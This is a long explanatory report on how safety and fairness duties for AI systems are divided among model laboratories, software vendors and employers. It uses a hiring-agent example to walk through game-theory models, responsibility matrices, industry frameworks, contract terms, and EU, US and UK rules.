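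A laboratory held responsible for every use of its AI might also forbid its use in hiring altogether, or withdraw from smaller markets. Many laboratories are foreign companies in the country making the rules. Reed and colleagues warn that different countries could impose conflicting requirements on the same supplier.

### The case for placing duties on deployers and users

An AI laboratory cannot foresee everything its customers will do. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that some risks arise only once a developer combines a model with particular tools in a particular setting, so risk management has to continue during deployment. Customers can correct some problems quickly. For example, an employer that has relied on an AI system and stopped reading half its job applications can start reading them again the same day.

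An employer that answered for nothing could also choose the cheapest agent and switch on every automatic feature.

The argument is stronger still when a user does harm on purpose. In *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, Solowey, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticises a proposed American law, the FAIRR Act, for weakening the requirement to consider a provider's state of mind before holding it liable for what its users do. Solowey argues that this is bad economics and conflicts with long-standing legal principles. In negligence cases, courts normally consider whether it would have made sense for the defendant to prevent the harm.

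This is a good argument against making a laboratory answer for every fraud committed with its model, but a weaker one against a duty to build in safeguards that are cheap and work for many customers, because those precautions are worth taking.

Duties on users also have to match what users can do. A recruiter can reasonably be required to read the applications on her screen, but not to discover a bias that appears only across thousands of rankings. A long list of duties would make recruiters more likely to become moral crumple zones, people who are blamed for failures they had little control over.

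### When a rule for one company backfires

Although both cases have merit, a regulator's choice to start with whichever company is easier to reach can go wrong. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, using game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose.

In the basic version of their model, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the laboratory, the vendor or both. The two companies agree how to split the revenue. The laboratory then chooses how safe to make the AI model, and the vendor can make it safer. Revenue rises in proportion to the final level of safety. Each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes, so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost.

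Suppose the laboratory and the vendor split the revenue equally, the final level of safety is *s*, and the laboratory supplies *l* of it. For simplicity, let revenue equal *s* and each company's cost equal the square of its own improvement. The laboratory then earns *s*/2 − *l*² and the vendor earns *s*/2 − (*s* − *l*)². Each company improves safety until a little more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each therefore contributes 0.25, and the product's safety reaches 0.5.

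Now suppose the regulator requires the vendor to reach 0.49, a level the product already exceeds. The laboratory now knows that the vendor must reach 0.49 regardless, so it can do nothing and leave the whole cost to the vendor. The vendor does the minimum, which still leaves it a tiny profit, and the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

| Rule | Laboratory's improvement | Final safety | Laboratory's profit | Vendor's profit |
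|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Vendor must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Laboratory must reach 0.5 and vendor 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but with these numbers any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and a minimum of 0.38 reduces it by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the laboratory earns more by carrying on as before, and above 0.5 the minimum raises safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum for the vendor alone will reduce safety however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also find this effect in simulations where the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

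The last row of the table shows that with suitable rules for both companies, the product is twice as safe and both earn more. A simple promise would not achieve this, because once the laboratory had done its part, the vendor would earn more by stopping early. Rules that apply to both companies let each rely on the other.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The model has one laboratory and, in the main proofs, one vendor. Safety is a single number that both can see, and both always obey the rules. The model also assumes that revenue rises with safety, but employers may not pay more for an agent that treats career gaps fairly. It shows how a rule could backfire, but not how often real rules do.

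*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one laboratory that sells to several competing companies, which pay the costs of any accidents. In this newer model, a minimum standard for either the laboratory or its customers never reduces total investment in safety, although a strict one cuts profits and may drive the laboratory out of the market or stop customers from using its AI. The analysis assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks.

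Tsoy attributes the difference to how the earlier model treats costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters a lot. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies split the revenue before the laboratory does any work, so the laboratory can leave the cost of safety to the vendor and keep its share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the price afterwards, and a less safe AI model is worth less to the buyer. A vendor that commits to a laboratory for years before seeing any test results is closer to Laufer and colleagues' case, while one that can renegotiate the price of each new version after testing it is closer to Tsoy's.

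Tsoy still finds that the laboratory may invest too little. Together, its customers would gain enough from a safer model to pay for the extra work, but each negotiates separately, so the laboratory does not receive the full value of the improvement.

If a regulator cannot tell which model is closer to its own market, it has good reason to pair any rule for vendors with one for laboratories. Neither model includes rejected applicants in the bargaining, so their protection may depend on how high the regulator sets the minimum.

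## Writing the division of duties down

Once companies have agreed who should be responsible for each duty, they need to record the agreement. A responsibility matrix names who does each task, and a contract makes some of those duties enforceable. Published frameworks suggest what to put in both, but most leave the hardest decisions to the companies.

### What a responsibility matrix records

The usual format is RACI, named after its four roles. For each task, someone is responsible (does the work), someone is accountable (answers for it), some people are consulted beforehand, and others are informed. Lee and colleagues list training data, model tuning, deployment and monitoring among the tasks that organisations assign this way.

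Suppose the hiring vendor fills in a row for bias testing. A data scientist runs the test, the head of product answers for it, a lawyer advises and the sales team hears the result. If the test is late, the head of product can tell the data scientist to drop other work.

That authority usually doesn't extend beyond the company. A matrix may make the employer accountable for a test that the vendor runs, but the employer's head of recruitment cannot give orders to the vendor's data scientist. A matrix that covers several companies therefore needs to be backed by a contract.

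### Frameworks for one organisation at a time

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve. One is that everyone in the organisation knows who does what to manage AI risk. Others cover suppliers, including a contingency plan for failures in high-risk systems that a third party provides. An employer that follows this advice will have a plan in case the hiring agent fails, but it still has to agree with the vendor on who will respond to the failure.

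NIST says its suggested actions are not a checklist, so the laboratory, the vendor and the employer could all follow the framework and still each leave the same task to the others.

The text of the NIST framework is also changing. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 version asks organisations to evaluate fairness and bias, and the revision may word this differently. A contract that says only "the vendor will follow the NIST framework" could therefore change in meaning. It is safer to name the version, or to write out the test the vendor must run.

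ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. It overlaps with NIST's framework, and NIST has published a table matching the framework's outcomes to clauses in the standard's final draft. The main practical difference is that an outside auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001. As with the certified start-up described earlier, certification does not establish that the company's products are safe.

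### Shared responsibility, borrowed from cloud computing

Cloud companies have long published tables that divide security work between themselves and their customers. A customer that rents bare machines secures almost everything that runs on them, while one that rents a finished application mainly looks after its own data, settings and user accounts.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, extends this idea to AI in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The framework divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Its central rule is that each activity should have "exactly one accountable party".

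CoSAI gives the example of a customer service chatbot that an attacker tricks into revealing personal data. The model developer is responsible for the model's weakness and for documenting it, and the platform company for keeping customers' systems separate. The application developer is responsible for checking inputs and restricting the chatbot's access to data. The organisation using the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data the chatbot could reach and for having an incident plan. Dividing responsibility this way is more useful than asking whose fault the leak was, because each company can check whether it met its own duties.

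CoSAI's own tables do not always follow its rule. For finished applications, its summary table marks the customer's part as "Shared" in four of the five layers. A longer table gives more detail, for example by assigning configuration and business rules in the application layer to the customer, and design and safety systems to the provider. For the hiring agent, this makes the employer responsible for switching on automatic rejection and the vendor responsible for offering it, but leaves unclear which of them should act when the setting starts to do harm.

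CoSAI also shifts accountability as agents become more independent. When people start every action, the organisation using the agent is mainly accountable for what the agent does. When people only approve or supervise actions, accountability shifts towards the application developer. When agents are more independent than that, the developer shares accountability with the company that supplies the agent platform, and the organisation using the agent still answers for the limits it sets. An employer could therefore increase the vendor's accountability by changing one setting so that people no longer review rejections. The vendor should at least record when a customer does this.

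CoSAI's framework is stronger on evidence. It asks companies to test the off switch monthly, or after each deployment, for agents that run mostly on their own, and quarterly for agents whose actions people approve or supervise. Its sample plan for a safety violation names an incident commander who can halt the agent within ten seconds, a duty that is easy to test because it has a named person and a time limit.

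None of the framework's eight roles covers people affected by a system they do not use, such as job applicants. CoSAI also leaves the consequences of failing to meet a duty to contracts, company policy and the law.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, offers a more detailed catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix. A control is a specific measure, such as restricting who can copy a model. Catteddu (2025), in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, explains that the catalogue shows which kind of company is responsible for each control and where companies share responsibility. The July 2026 version has 247 controls and guidance for five roles, including model providers, application providers and customers.

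A vendor can publish its own answers to a 320-question assessment or pay for an outside audit. The audit is more useful to a buyer because the self-assessment relies only on the vendor's word.

In *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, Bregkou (2026) compares the catalogue with other frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 59% of the catalogue's controls, the EU's AI Act 20% and NIST's framework 7%. The low figures mostly reflect different purposes, since NIST's framework describes outcomes and leaves measures such as data-centre security to other NIST publications. Still, they suggest that a vendor can't rely on one certificate to satisfy every customer.

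Catteddu's catalogue lists nine categories of threat, including data poisoning, model theft and service failures, but none for unfair treatment. An employer buying a hiring agent should check which controls an audit covered before treating it as evidence that the agent is fair.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that company case studies were added in May. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, starts from the position that organisations deploying agents, and the people overseeing them, remain accountable for what the agents do.

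IMDA suggests how to divide the work inside an organisation. Leaders decide which uses to permit, product teams build, test and monitor the agent, security teams look for attacks, and users report problems. PwC Singapore divided duties in a similar way for an agent that drafts internal reports. The owner of each use is accountable for responsible use, a risk team advises, and specialists check the drafts. The team that built the agent also watches for changes to the underlying model, a job that a company could easily forget to assign.

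IMDA recommends that contracts with suppliers cover security, performance and data protection. It also recommends asking suppliers for logs of the agent's actions and a separate identity for each agent. If the supplier cannot provide these, the organisation can restrict the agent's access to sensitive data or choose another product. This advice particularly helps small buyers, because they can limit how they use a product without the supplier's consent.

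The pharmaceutical company MSD applies this kind of limit by default. It confines agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's own systems, because the vendor may not have tested them on anyone else's.

IMDA's recruitment example is X0PA, a Singaporean software vendor whose agents score and rank candidates. Recruiters approve the shortlist and the final choice. X0PA trains them to recognise situations the agents handle badly, including unusual career paths. A recruiter with this training is more likely to question a low score for someone who took four years off to care for a parent.

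Training also puts more of the burden on the recruiter, so somebody should check whether it works. IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they decide. Reviewers who rarely overrule the agent and decide very quickly may be approving everything. But IMDA's framework leaves a vendor like X0PA and its customers to negotiate how to divide duties between them.

### Following one risk through the chain

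*RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (Matsumoto and Ema, 2020) starts with a particular harm instead of a list of roles. Matsumoto and Ema developed the model at the University of Tokyo, partly because Japanese AI services often depend on separate companies for data, models and computing. A team describes a harm and lists every factor that could allow it, in the AI system, at the service provider and among users. The team then links these factors in order and chooses the links where a control would be most cost-effective.

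The worked example is a hiring system that an employer built itself. The system recommends whether each applicant should pass, and recruiters make the decision with their manager's approval. One harm in the example is inaccurate predictions for people of a particular country, race, gender or age. The chain of causes starts with unbalanced training data, continues with results that nobody can explain, and ends with recruiters who rely on the system without knowing it is harsh on one group. Possible controls include balancing the data, recording results by group and warning the recruiters.

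The example also has a gap, because its accuracy check can miss an update that passes fewer applicants from one group. The system retrains on new data and updates itself daily unless its accuracy falls below 70%. Matsumoto and Ema measure accuracy as the share of applicants passed by the system who later get job offers. If 100 people apply from each of two groups, the old version might pass 60 from each, and 85 of those 120 might get offers, which is 71%. If the new version passes 15 fewer from one group, including ten who would have got offers, 75 of 105 get offers. That is still 71%, so the update goes live.

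The company might have a record of results by group, but the update rule does not use it. A second condition, requiring a review if any group's pass rate falls by more than a set amount, would fix this. Drawing the chain is a good way to find tasks that belong in a responsibility matrix, though the team still has to add names and deadlines.

| Instrument | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
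| Responsibility matrix | Who does and answers for each task | Authority over another company |
| NIST's framework | Outcomes for each organisation | Which company does what |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI, in a form auditors can check | Whether a particular product is safe |
| CoSAI's framework | A usual owner for many tasks, and the evidence to keep | Who leads on shared tasks, and the consequences of failure |
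| AI Controls Matrix | Detailed measures and their owners | Many harms other than security failures |
| Singapore's framework | The deployer's accountability, and topics for contracts | The exact split with suppliers |
| Risk Chain Model | How causes combine into one harm | Names and deadlines |

### What contracts add

The hiring chain has two main contracts, one between the laboratory and the vendor and one between the vendor and the employer. Applicants are not party to either contract, and the laboratory and the employer usually have no contract with each other.

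| Term | What it does | What the employer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Promises that a statement is true or that the product meets a standard | Does it cover fair rankings, or only that the product matches its manual? |
| Usage policy | Forbids certain uses | Does it permit automatic rejection? |
| Liability cap | Limits how much one company can recover from the other | Is the cap far below the likely loss? |
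| Indemnity | Commits one company to cover the other's losses from certain claims | Does it cover discrimination claims, or only copyright? |
| Audit right | Lets the customer inspect records or test the product | Does it reach the laboratory's part of the system? |
| Notice of model changes | Gives warning before an update | How long is the warning, and can the customer keep the old version for a while? |

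These terms affect one another. Suppose the employer pays the vendor $30,000 a year, the vendor agrees to cover any discrimination claims the agent causes, and those claims cost the employer $200,000. If the contract caps all the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the employer recovers $30,000 and bears the other $170,000. If the cap does not apply to the indemnity, the employer could recover the full $200,000.

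A vendor's promises to employers can also fail because of its contract with the laboratory. The vendor may promise employers 30 days' notice of model changes when the laboratory gives it only 14. It may grant employers an audit right but be unable to let anyone examine the laboratory's model. The vendor should get each promise from the laboratory before making it to the employer.

A usage policy mainly protects the company that writes it. If the laboratory forbids hiring decisions without human review and the employer rejects applicants automatically, the laboratory can cut off the service or deny that it approved the use. Applicants benefit only if the laboratory or the vendor checks what employers do.

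Contract terms depend largely on bargaining power. Large suppliers can impose standard terms on small customers, but British banks secured better terms with their regulator's backing. The vendor may be in the weakest position because it buys from a powerful laboratory and sells to large employers. It could owe its customers far more than it can recover from the laboratory.

A small customer should first ask for terms that cost the vendor little, such as notice of updates and a record of the model version. An unlimited indemnity could bankrupt a small vendor, so the vendor will probably refuse it.

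### A matrix for the hiring chain

The three companies might draw up the matrix below, in which "leads" means a company answers for the task and does most of the work, and "helps" means it does part of the work or gives advice.

| Task | Laboratory | Vendor | Employer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias test | Helps | Leads | Helps | No role |
| Logging | Helps | Leads | Helps | No role |
| Update notice | Leads | Told | | No role |
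| Complaint handling | No role | Helps | Leads | Told |
| Stopping the system | Told | Helps | Leads | Told |
| Incident report | Told | Leads | Helps | Told |

The vendor leads on bias tests because it can run the agent repeatedly, but it needs the employer's figures on who got shortlisted. The vendor also leads on logging because its software sits between the other two companies, and on incident reports because it can reach every employer that uses the agent. The employer leads on complaints because it is the only company applicants know. It also leads on stopping the system, using a switch that the vendor provides.

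Applicants don't take the lead on any duty because they have no access to the system. But if they are told how to complain, and told when the employer has stopped using the agent on their applications, they can at least ask for a person to review those applications again.

The blank cell means that nobody considered whether the employer should hear about updates. A decision to leave the employer out would appear as "No role". The mistake is easy to make because the laboratory's customer is the vendor, and the matrix still looks sound because every task has exactly one lead.

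### An update goes wrong

Each month, 40 people from each of two groups apply to the employer, and the agent shortlists 60% of each group. In mid-February, the laboratory tells the vendor that a new version of the model is ready and that the old one will stop running at the end of May. The vendor checks that the new version ranks applications well and switches to it on 1 March. It does not repeat the bias test, because the matrix lists who leads the test but not when to run it.

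After the switch, the agent shortlists 45% of one group and still 60% of the other. The ratio is 0.75 (45 ÷ 60), which fails the US four-fifths guideline. Failing it is a reason to investigate but does not by itself prove discrimination.

The employer is the only company with the figures to notice this, assuming enough applicants volunteer their group. But small numbers make the monthly ratio unreliable. With 40 applicants in each group, a fault this large would push the ratio below 0.8 in only about six months out of ten. Without any fault, chance would push that group's ratio below 0.8 in roughly one month out of nine. In March, the agent shortlists 18 people from one group and 23 from the other, a ratio of 0.78. The recruitment analyst has not heard about the update and attributes the result to chance.

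In early June, the analyst adds up three months of figures. The agent has shortlisted 54 of 120 people from one group and 72 of 120 from the other. If the agent treated the groups alike, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 50 times. The employer switches off automatic rejection that day and calls the vendor. The vendor's logs show the change of model on 1 March.

By then, the laboratory has stopped running the old version, so the vendor cannot go back to it.

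| Party | Could it see the fall? | Could it fix the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | No, because it does not see who gets shortlisted | Yes, by restoring the old version or retraining the new one |
| Vendor | Only with group figures from employers | Partly, by going back before the end of May or changing the agent's instructions |
| Employer | Yes, but slowly | No, but it could stop the rejections |
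| Applicant | No | No |

At the old rate, about 18 more people from the affected group would have made the shortlist. Nobody knows which 18, so recruiters have to read all 66 applications from that group that the agent rejected. If 50 similar employers use the agent and the update has the same effect at each, about 900 people have lost a place on a shortlist.

The employer's cell in the row for update notices was empty. If the employer had known about the update in February, it could have asked the vendor to run the previous quarter's applications through both versions. Both runs would have used the same applicants, so differences between applicants could not have explained a 15-point gap. The vendor could then have kept the old version while the laboratory looked for the cause.

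The task needs two rows, one in which the laboratory tells the vendor and one in which the vendor tells the employer. Writing "told" in the blank cell would not be enough, because the laboratory has no contract with the employer and may not know the employer exists. Any task that passes through two contracts probably needs two rows as well.

The bias-test row also failed, even though every cell was filled in. Each task needs a time or a triggering event, and its lead needs access to whatever the work requires. The times below are examples.

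| Task | When | What the lead needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bias test | Before launch, before every update and each quarter | Early access to the new model, and the employer's past applications and group figures |
| Logging | At every decision | The model version from the laboratory and the final decision from the employer |
| Update notice, laboratory to vendor | 45 days before the change | A named contact at the vendor |
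| Update notice, vendor to employer | 30 days before the change | The laboratory's notice, and a named contact at the employer |
| Complaint handling | Reply within 14 days | The vendor's record of the decision |
| Stopping the system | Within an hour, with a practice run each quarter | A switch that works without the vendor's help |
| Incident report | Within two days of confirming a fault | The employer's figures and a list of other affected customers |

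The stopping row worked in this incident because the employer could turn off automatic rejection itself and was willing to do so. If only the vendor had been able to turn it off, the employer would have kept rejecting people while it waited for a reply.

### Whether written duties reduce harm

There is little direct evidence that these instruments reduce harm. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* left evaluation of its effectiveness to future work. The benefits NIST expected were mostly better processes, clearer roles and more awareness of risk. These could well prevent harm, but a company can have all of them and still run a harmful system.

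Company case studies do not supply the missing evidence. One of IMDA's examples is Dayos, a business software company that lets an agent resolve simple IT requests and leaves riskier ones to people. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licensing costs, but the case study gives no count of the agent's mistakes. Matsumoto and Ema's hiring example is hypothetical. CoSAI says that clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing during incidents", but it does not describe a trial in which this happened.

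The IBM developers interviewed by Lee and colleagues lacked reliable ways to tell whether their safeguards worked. Other studies cited in the paper found that practitioners were unsure which framework applied to them and struggled to fit the frameworks into their daily work. Another framework could make both problems worse.

The case for a matrix therefore rests mainly on common sense. People are more likely to do a task if they know it is theirs, and an unassigned task is easier to spot in a table than in two long contracts. A company can get better evidence by running a drill. It could run invented applications through a test copy of the agent, lower one group's scores, and time how long it takes someone to notice, reach the right person and stop the system. CoSAI recommends exercises that include vendors. A drill measures the response rather than the harm, but it is a much better test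 than counting completed cells.

### Signs that the division exists only on paper

- A company has a duty but cannot get the data, logs or model version it needs to carry it out.
- Several companies share a task and none of them leads.
- Nobody can name the person who could stop the system tonight, or that person has never tried.
- The matrix has names but no dates or triggers.
- The matrix promises notice of updates, while the contract lets the supplier change the model without warning.
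- The vendor has promised the employer something that the laboratory never promised the vendor.
- Recruiters answer for faults that only the vendor or the laboratory could find.
- The people named in the matrix have left the company or have never seen it.
- The model has changed several times since anyone last revised the matrix.

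## What law and voluntary commitments assign to each actor

Companies can divide many duties by contract, but governments assign some regardless of what the contract says. The EU has the most complete rules for dividing AI duties, though most of them do not yet apply to products like the hiring agent. In the United States, each state law covers only part of the supply chain, and the White House Accord covers only the six companies that signed it.

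### Which EU rules apply now

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, with different rules starting on different dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of those dates in July 2026.

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for hiring and other listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
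| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine model developers since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

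The EU blamed the delay to the high-risk rules on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The Commission had proposed to apply them once the standards were ready. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators chose fixed dates instead, so companies may have to comply before all the standards exist.

If a vendor puts its hiring agent on sale before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only if the vendor later changes the design significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer that buys a hiring agent in 2028 should therefore check whether the duties apply to that agent.

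### What EU providers and deployers must do

The AI Act counts recruitment as a high-risk use, so the vendor, as the system's provider, will have most of the duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data, test its accuracy, and design the agent so that people can oversee it. The vendor must also keep technical documents, build in logging, write instructions for employers, and monitor the agent after sale.

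The employer, as deployer, must follow those instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and applicants that it uses the system. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the agent and inform the vendor and the authorities. Public bodies, some providers of public services, lenders and certain insurers must also assess the effect on people's rights before they start using a system, but most private employers do not have to.

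The Act imposes no separate duties on recruiters or applicants, but it gives applicants a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

The Omnibus weakened one duty that already applied to both companies. They previously had to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to support this.

The European Union also made bias testing easier. The exception for using data such as ethnicity originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, but it now extends to deployers and to other AI systems, where this is strictly necessary. A company relying on the exception cannot share the data with other parties, so the employer would have to compare the groups itself and send the vendor only the totals, even though the vendor is better placed to run the test.

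### When a customer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if any of three events occurs. activeMind.legal's *Article 25* quotes the first two.

- The company puts its own name or trademark on the system. A contract can still allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies the system, for example by retraining the hiring agent on its own past decisions.
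- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The third event is the easiest to miss, because an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank CVs could become a provider, with all the vendor's duties, without writing any software.

The original provider is then no longer responsible for that version of the system, but it must help the new provider. The European Union has specified that this help includes technical documents, information about the system's known limitations and failures, and access for testing. An original provider that doesn't give this help can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

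However, a provider avoids the duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers will probably add such a clause to their terms.

### What model developers owe downstream

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. This includes its intended tasks, its acceptable uses, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer must also publish a summary of that data. Developers of open-source models do not have to supply the information for downstream companies unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of any model that poses systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk.

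From December 2027, the hiring vendor and the laboratory will also need a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. This duty is in Article 25 too, so the Omnibus delayed it with the rest of the high-risk rules.

When a vendor builds a laboratory's model into a product, the laboratory keeps the model duties. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* notes an exception for laboratories that explicitly exclude the EU market. A vendor that still sells a product in the EU can inherit the model duties, so it should check the laboratory's terms for this exclusion.

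A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The Commission's guidelines presume a change is significant when it uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The modifier's duties cover only its modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

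### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to developers of the most powerful models. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers whose models exceed it must publish a report on each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

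New York's governor and legislature rewrote the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The main differences are faster incident reporting, a new office to oversee developers, and higher fines for repeat violations. Neither law assigns duties to hiring vendors or employers.

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The state postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. Under the new law, developers of tools for important decisions, including hiring, must give deployers documentation. Deployers must tell people about the tool, explain unfavourable decisions, and offer a way to correct data and get a human review. The 2024 requirements never took effect, so companies should rely on the current text rather than older summaries.

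The new law gives rejected applicants more practical help than California's, but it dropped the general duty to prevent discrimination. An employer could explain each rejection without ever checking whether the agent rejects one group more often than others.

Bills in Congress also divide duties differently. As introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of advanced models to submit them for government testing before release. The AI LEAD Act, introduced the same month, would treat a deployer that substantially modified a product as a developer.

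### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on the most powerful models, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which runs the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

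The accord had no deadlines at first. On 3 December, the companies agreed to the following dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
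| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These dates make it easier to see whether a company has acted. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

The auditor's job is also narrow. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes the accord as asking for assessments of whether controls "are operating as intended". The companies set those controls themselves, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as intended.

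The named risks are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. The accord assigns no duties to downstream developers or deployers and does not specifically address fairness.

### The United Kingdom's regulated users

The United Kingdom relies mainly on existing regulators and puts most of the responsibility on the organisation that uses the AI. An employer, for example, is liable for discrimination under equality law. If it rejects a job applicant by a fully automated decision, data protection law also requires it to let the applicant contest the decision and have a human intervene.

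Financial regulation goes further by assigning responsibility to named individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a senior manager at a bank is responsible for a particular area of its business and can be penalised for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. This makes it much harder for a bank to leave a duty with no one responsible for it, but the manager may still know little about a model that another company trained. Reed and colleagues cite a 2026 review for the Financial Conduct Authority, the Mills Review, which recognised that regulators may struggle to identify who is really responsible for a decision made through AI.

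### Duties compared

"None" in the table means none under that regime. General laws on discrimination and privacy may still apply.

| Regime | Model developer | Downstream developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, now | Document the model and inform companies downstream; assess systemic risks | Tell people when they are dealing with AI; support staff training | Label deepfakes; support staff training |
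| EU, high-risk uses from December 2027 | Agree in writing what help to give | Manage risks, test, document, log and monitor | Oversee the system, keep logs, inform workers and applicants |
| California, SB 53 | Publish safety plans and model reports | None | None |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California | None | None |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Mainly if it supplies a tool for important decisions | Give deployers documentation | Notify, explain, correct data and offer human review |
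| United Kingdom | No general AI duty | Data protection duties if it handles applicants' data | Equality, data protection and sector rules |
| White House Accord | Controls, safety team, auditor and board committee (six companies) | None | None |

### Who must report an incident

Incident reporting laws vary in who has to report, and how quickly.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
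| EU, high-risk systems | Provider | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 15 days, or less for deaths and the widest harms |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Model developer | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| California | Developer of a frontier model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
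| New York, from January 2027 | Developer of a frontier model | New state office | 72 hours |

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems probably has little effect before December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that define those systems, though not the duty itself.

The laws also define incidents differently. In the EU, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights can count as a serious incident, so discrimination by a hiring agent could qualify. California's law covers events such as deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, but would not cover unfair rejections of job applicants.

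EU law also requires the vendor to inform deployers when it corrects a high-risk system that does not comply with the rules. But if the fault is in the laboratory's model, other vendors that use the same model may learn of it only from the laboratory or a regulator.

### A firm that fine-tunes a model and sells the result

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words). A small firm downloads the model, trains it further on 100 million tokens of old job applications, and sells the result to employers as a hiring agent.

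A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the laboratory and 4.2 × 10¹⁹ for the firm. The EU threshold for becoming a model provider is a third of the laboratory's figure, or 2.1 × 10²⁴, which is 50,000 times what the firm used. If the firm could not find out or estimate the laboratory's figure, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²², still about 800 times what the firm used.

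| Regime | The firm's duties |
|---|---|
| EU model rules | None, because it is far below the threshold |
| EU high-risk rules | All of a provider's duties from December 2027, because it sells a hiring system |
| California and New York laws on frontier models | None, because it used too little computing |
| Colorado | Documentation for employers from January 2027 |
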